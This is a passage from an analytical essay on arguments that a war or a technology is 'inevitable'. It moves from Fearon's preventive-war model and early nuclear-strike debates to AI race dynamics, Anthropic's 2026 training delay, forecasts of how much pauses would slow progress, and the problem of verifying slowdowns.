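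But the rival can't commit itself to keeping the agreement. Once it has grown stronger, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60 points from a war, so it will refuse any division that gives it less than 60. The declining country will then get at most 40, which is less than the 50 it can get by fighting today. So it attacks, although both countries would have preferred a lasting agreement.

In general, let *p* be the declining country's chance of winning now, *q* its chance later, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to it and to its rival, as shares of what they are fighting over. War now is worth *p* − *a*, and the best peace it can hope for later is worth *q* + *b*. It does better to fight when

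*p* − *q* > *a* + *b*.

The declining country does better to fight now only if its chance of winning is expected to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the example, the fall is 30 points and the combined losses are 20. If each side lost 20 points from fighting instead of 10, the declining country would do better to wait. Fearon's own model also includes what the rival could concede before it becomes strong, which makes war less attractive than in this example.

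In this example, the declining country gets peace on worse terms if it waits, so a later war isn't inevitable. Fearon stressed that such a country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. The sound version of the argument therefore doesn't require Moltke's first premise, that war is unavoidable. It depends on a large and predictable shift in power, fairly small losses from fighting, and a rival whose promises nobody can enforce. People can sometimes change that last condition, for example by letting inspectors count each other's weapons.

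### Striking before the Soviet Union had the bomb

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built them, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country except a firm ally have the bomb, and would destroy any other country's ability to make one. Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. Some American officers and officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union outright, before it was too late.

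They were right that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, which it first tested in August 1949. They were also right that a later war would be much worse, because within a few decades each side could destroy the other several times over. If the later war would be 100 times as bad as the early one, and the early one would rule it out for good, then fighting early reduces the expected harm whenever the chance of the later war is above 1%, so the argument doesn't require the later war to be inevitable.

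It is very doubtful, though, that an attack in 1948 would have ruled out a later war. The United States had few bombs, and a 1950 review of American strategy concluded that nuclear attacks alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender. Even if it had been defeated, its scientists and those of other countries would still have known how to build the bomb, so the United States might have had to attack repeatedly. The calculation also leaves out less destructive ways of lowering the later risk, such as deterrence and arms control, and the wrong of killing millions of people for what their government might do one day.

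Harry Truman's government rejected preventive war, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since the Soviet test. That is decent evidence against a very high risk but weak evidence against a moderate one. The chance of getting through 77 years without nuclear war is about one in 3,000 if the risk is 10% a year, about 10% if it is 3%, and 46% if it is 1%. People who thought nuclear war was bound to follow within a few years were wrong, but the yearly risk may still have been 1%, with war avoided so far by luck.

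### Snow's certainty and Hellman's

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow gave a speech to American scientists, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He warned that if enough countries made enough nuclear weapons, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty within ten years at most. Snow thought an agreement to restrict the weapons also carried risks, but that these were finite, and that a sane person wouldn't hesitate to choose a risk over a certain disaster.

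He was wrong about the date. There has been no accidental nuclear explosion, although there have been accidents, including two crashes in the 1960s in which the ordinary explosives inside American hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. If "certainty" means a 99% chance within ten years, the yearly risk would be about 37%, and the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without an explosion would be about one in 16 trillion.

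Snow's prediction was conditional on the arms race continuing and the weapons spreading. Governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of the weapons. Only nine countries have them today, far fewer than many people expected at the time. Warnings like Snow's may have helped, making his prediction less likely to come true, though this would be hard to prove.

He contrasts a risk with a certainty, just as supporters of a preventive strike compared a risky action now with certain disaster later. Almost any action looks reasonable next to certain disaster, so it matters how much harm the action would do if the disaster turned out not to be certain. An unnecessary treaty would leave two countries with fewer weapons than they wanted, while an unnecessary nuclear attack would kill millions of people.

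Hellman concluded from the game of Russian roulette that people must stop playing, by which he meant giving up war itself. This was closer to Snow's conclusion than to Moltke's. By "inevitable", Hellman meant what will happen if people carry on as they are, so the aim is to lower the yearly risk. A child who lives for 80 years has a 55% chance of seeing a nuclear war if the risk is 1% a year, 33% if it is 0.5%, and 8% if it is 0.1%.

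Most current estimates are below 1% a year. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked nuclear experts and people with strong forecasting records for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median forecaster 1%. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year, which would mean an average wait of about 400 or 2,000 years. For the child, the chance would be 18% or 4%. Nobody can check such figures against a record of past nuclear wars, and the fivefold gap between the two groups suggests how uncertain they are. Smaller nuclear wars would add to the risk.

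### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing it, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By the end of that year, the two men had helped to found OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

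Moltke's argument was about when to start a war, while Altman's was about who should build a technology. But a company that wants to be first has to work fast, so trying to change who builds AI can also change when it arrives and how carefully people build it. Even if someone is certain to build advanced AI eventually, it is still undecided who will build it, when, and how carefully, and most of the danger depends on these three things.

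Whether the argument succeeds can depend on how much competition adds to the risk. Suppose a careless company building advanced AI alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company, whose own system would carry a 10% risk, is deciding whether to join in. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters, joining lowers the average risk to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, adding six percentage points to each one's risk, the average becomes 21%, slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out.

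The argument also treats AI as a one-time harm, where one company's system replaces another's, but the harm may be repeatable. If the careful company finishes first and the careless one builds its system a year later anyway, people run both risks. The total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, which is worse than the 20% risk from the careless company's system alone. The careful company could reply that its system will help to protect people from the second. If that protection halves the second risk, the total falls to 19%, only just below 20%.

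Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives reasons of this kind for working on the most advanced systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do.

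Amodei expects Anthropic to reduce the risk mainly by influencing other companies. It hires people who care about safety practices, and other companies notice and adopt the same practices, which he calls a race to the top. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He concedes this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.

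The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to gain influence over safety standards, that this encourages others to race, and that even Anthropic's best standards are far too low. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't.

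Amodei called the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in an earlier essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz summarises the same essay as accepting that others will build AI regardless. These views are consistent, since an event can be unavoidable even if its outcome isn't. But the belief that others will build AI can also be self-fulfilling, if each company builds it because it expects the others to.

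### Whether people could hold back

Katja Grace, whose friends' attitude to covid began this discussion, questioned that belief in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people have often given up or greatly slowed technologies that looked valuable. Almost nobody clones humans, for example, and American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common and sometimes deadly bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also doubted that competitors have as much reason to race as they think, because they gain little by finishing first if the system is likely to kill everyone, including its builders.

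One objection she answers is that people would have to go without powerful AI forever, and die when the sun swallows the Earth. But people can delay AI without giving it up forever, and they have billions of years before the sun does this, so it is no reason to build AI this decade. Another objection is that safety research achieves little until dangerous systems are close, so an early delay gains nothing. This objection is stronger, and Amodei makes a similar point about calls for a pause in 2023. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

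Her examples of restraint are imperfect parallels to AI. Cloning people wouldn't make a country richer or its army stronger, and strep A vaccines wouldn't have given anyone an advantage in war. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly pessimistic about restraint, particularly between countries, but adds that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

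The usual answer to Grace is that if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on. How much delay that leaves depends on how far behind they are. If a company is two months ahead of everyone else and stops for six weeks, nobody overtakes it, and each new capability can arrive up to six weeks late. If it stops for a year, its nearest rival overtakes it after two months, so the delay is at most two months. A company that isn't in the lead causes no direct delay by stopping.

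According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So if every American company stopped, competition from China could limit the delay to about a year. This assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed with nobody to follow. Mowshowitz doubts they would, and if he is right, the United States has more time.

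In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who describes a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among some of the people building AI. She says some would welcome being stopped by an outside force but feel that they can't stop on their own. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that on the day the letter came out, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". This is consistent with his 2015 view that stopping AI was almost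 definitely impossible, since slowing AI is different from stopping it.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

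The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, calculated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The estimate is small partly because Anthropic is holding back so little, so it gives less support than it seems to for the view that holding back is pointless. While the training run waits, researchers can keep finding better methods, with help from existing models, and make up much of the lost time once training begins. Other measures do much better in the same forecasts. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei wants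 the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60–90-day figures also generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Such a wait has a larger effect than a single late training run because it recurs with each new model and slows the research itself.

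The forecast delay of two or three days also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, a rival is less likely to catch up by theft. If it uses them to improve alignment, its own model will be safer whenever it arrives. Either improvement could be worth much more than the delay.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic lost any time, or what it did with that time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risks, but says only Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished.

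This is Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce. Two companies might both prefer to slow down together, but each will keep going if it can't check that the other has slowed. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have, and describes this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Verification would be harder between countries, because the Chinese and American governments would have to let each other check what their largest computers are doing.

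According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and should aim for 2040. Its plan includes a pause of a couple of years by the United States and China, with measures against cheating. Semafor's *View* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set aside politics and greed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause at once and negotiate. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

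Under that plan, the claim that someone else will build it would be tested by negotiating, and would justify going ahead only after negotiations had failed. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz takes this to be about America or Anthropic pausing while China continues, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined it. In that case, his point about rivals would no longer apply, but he would still have his other reasons, which are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.
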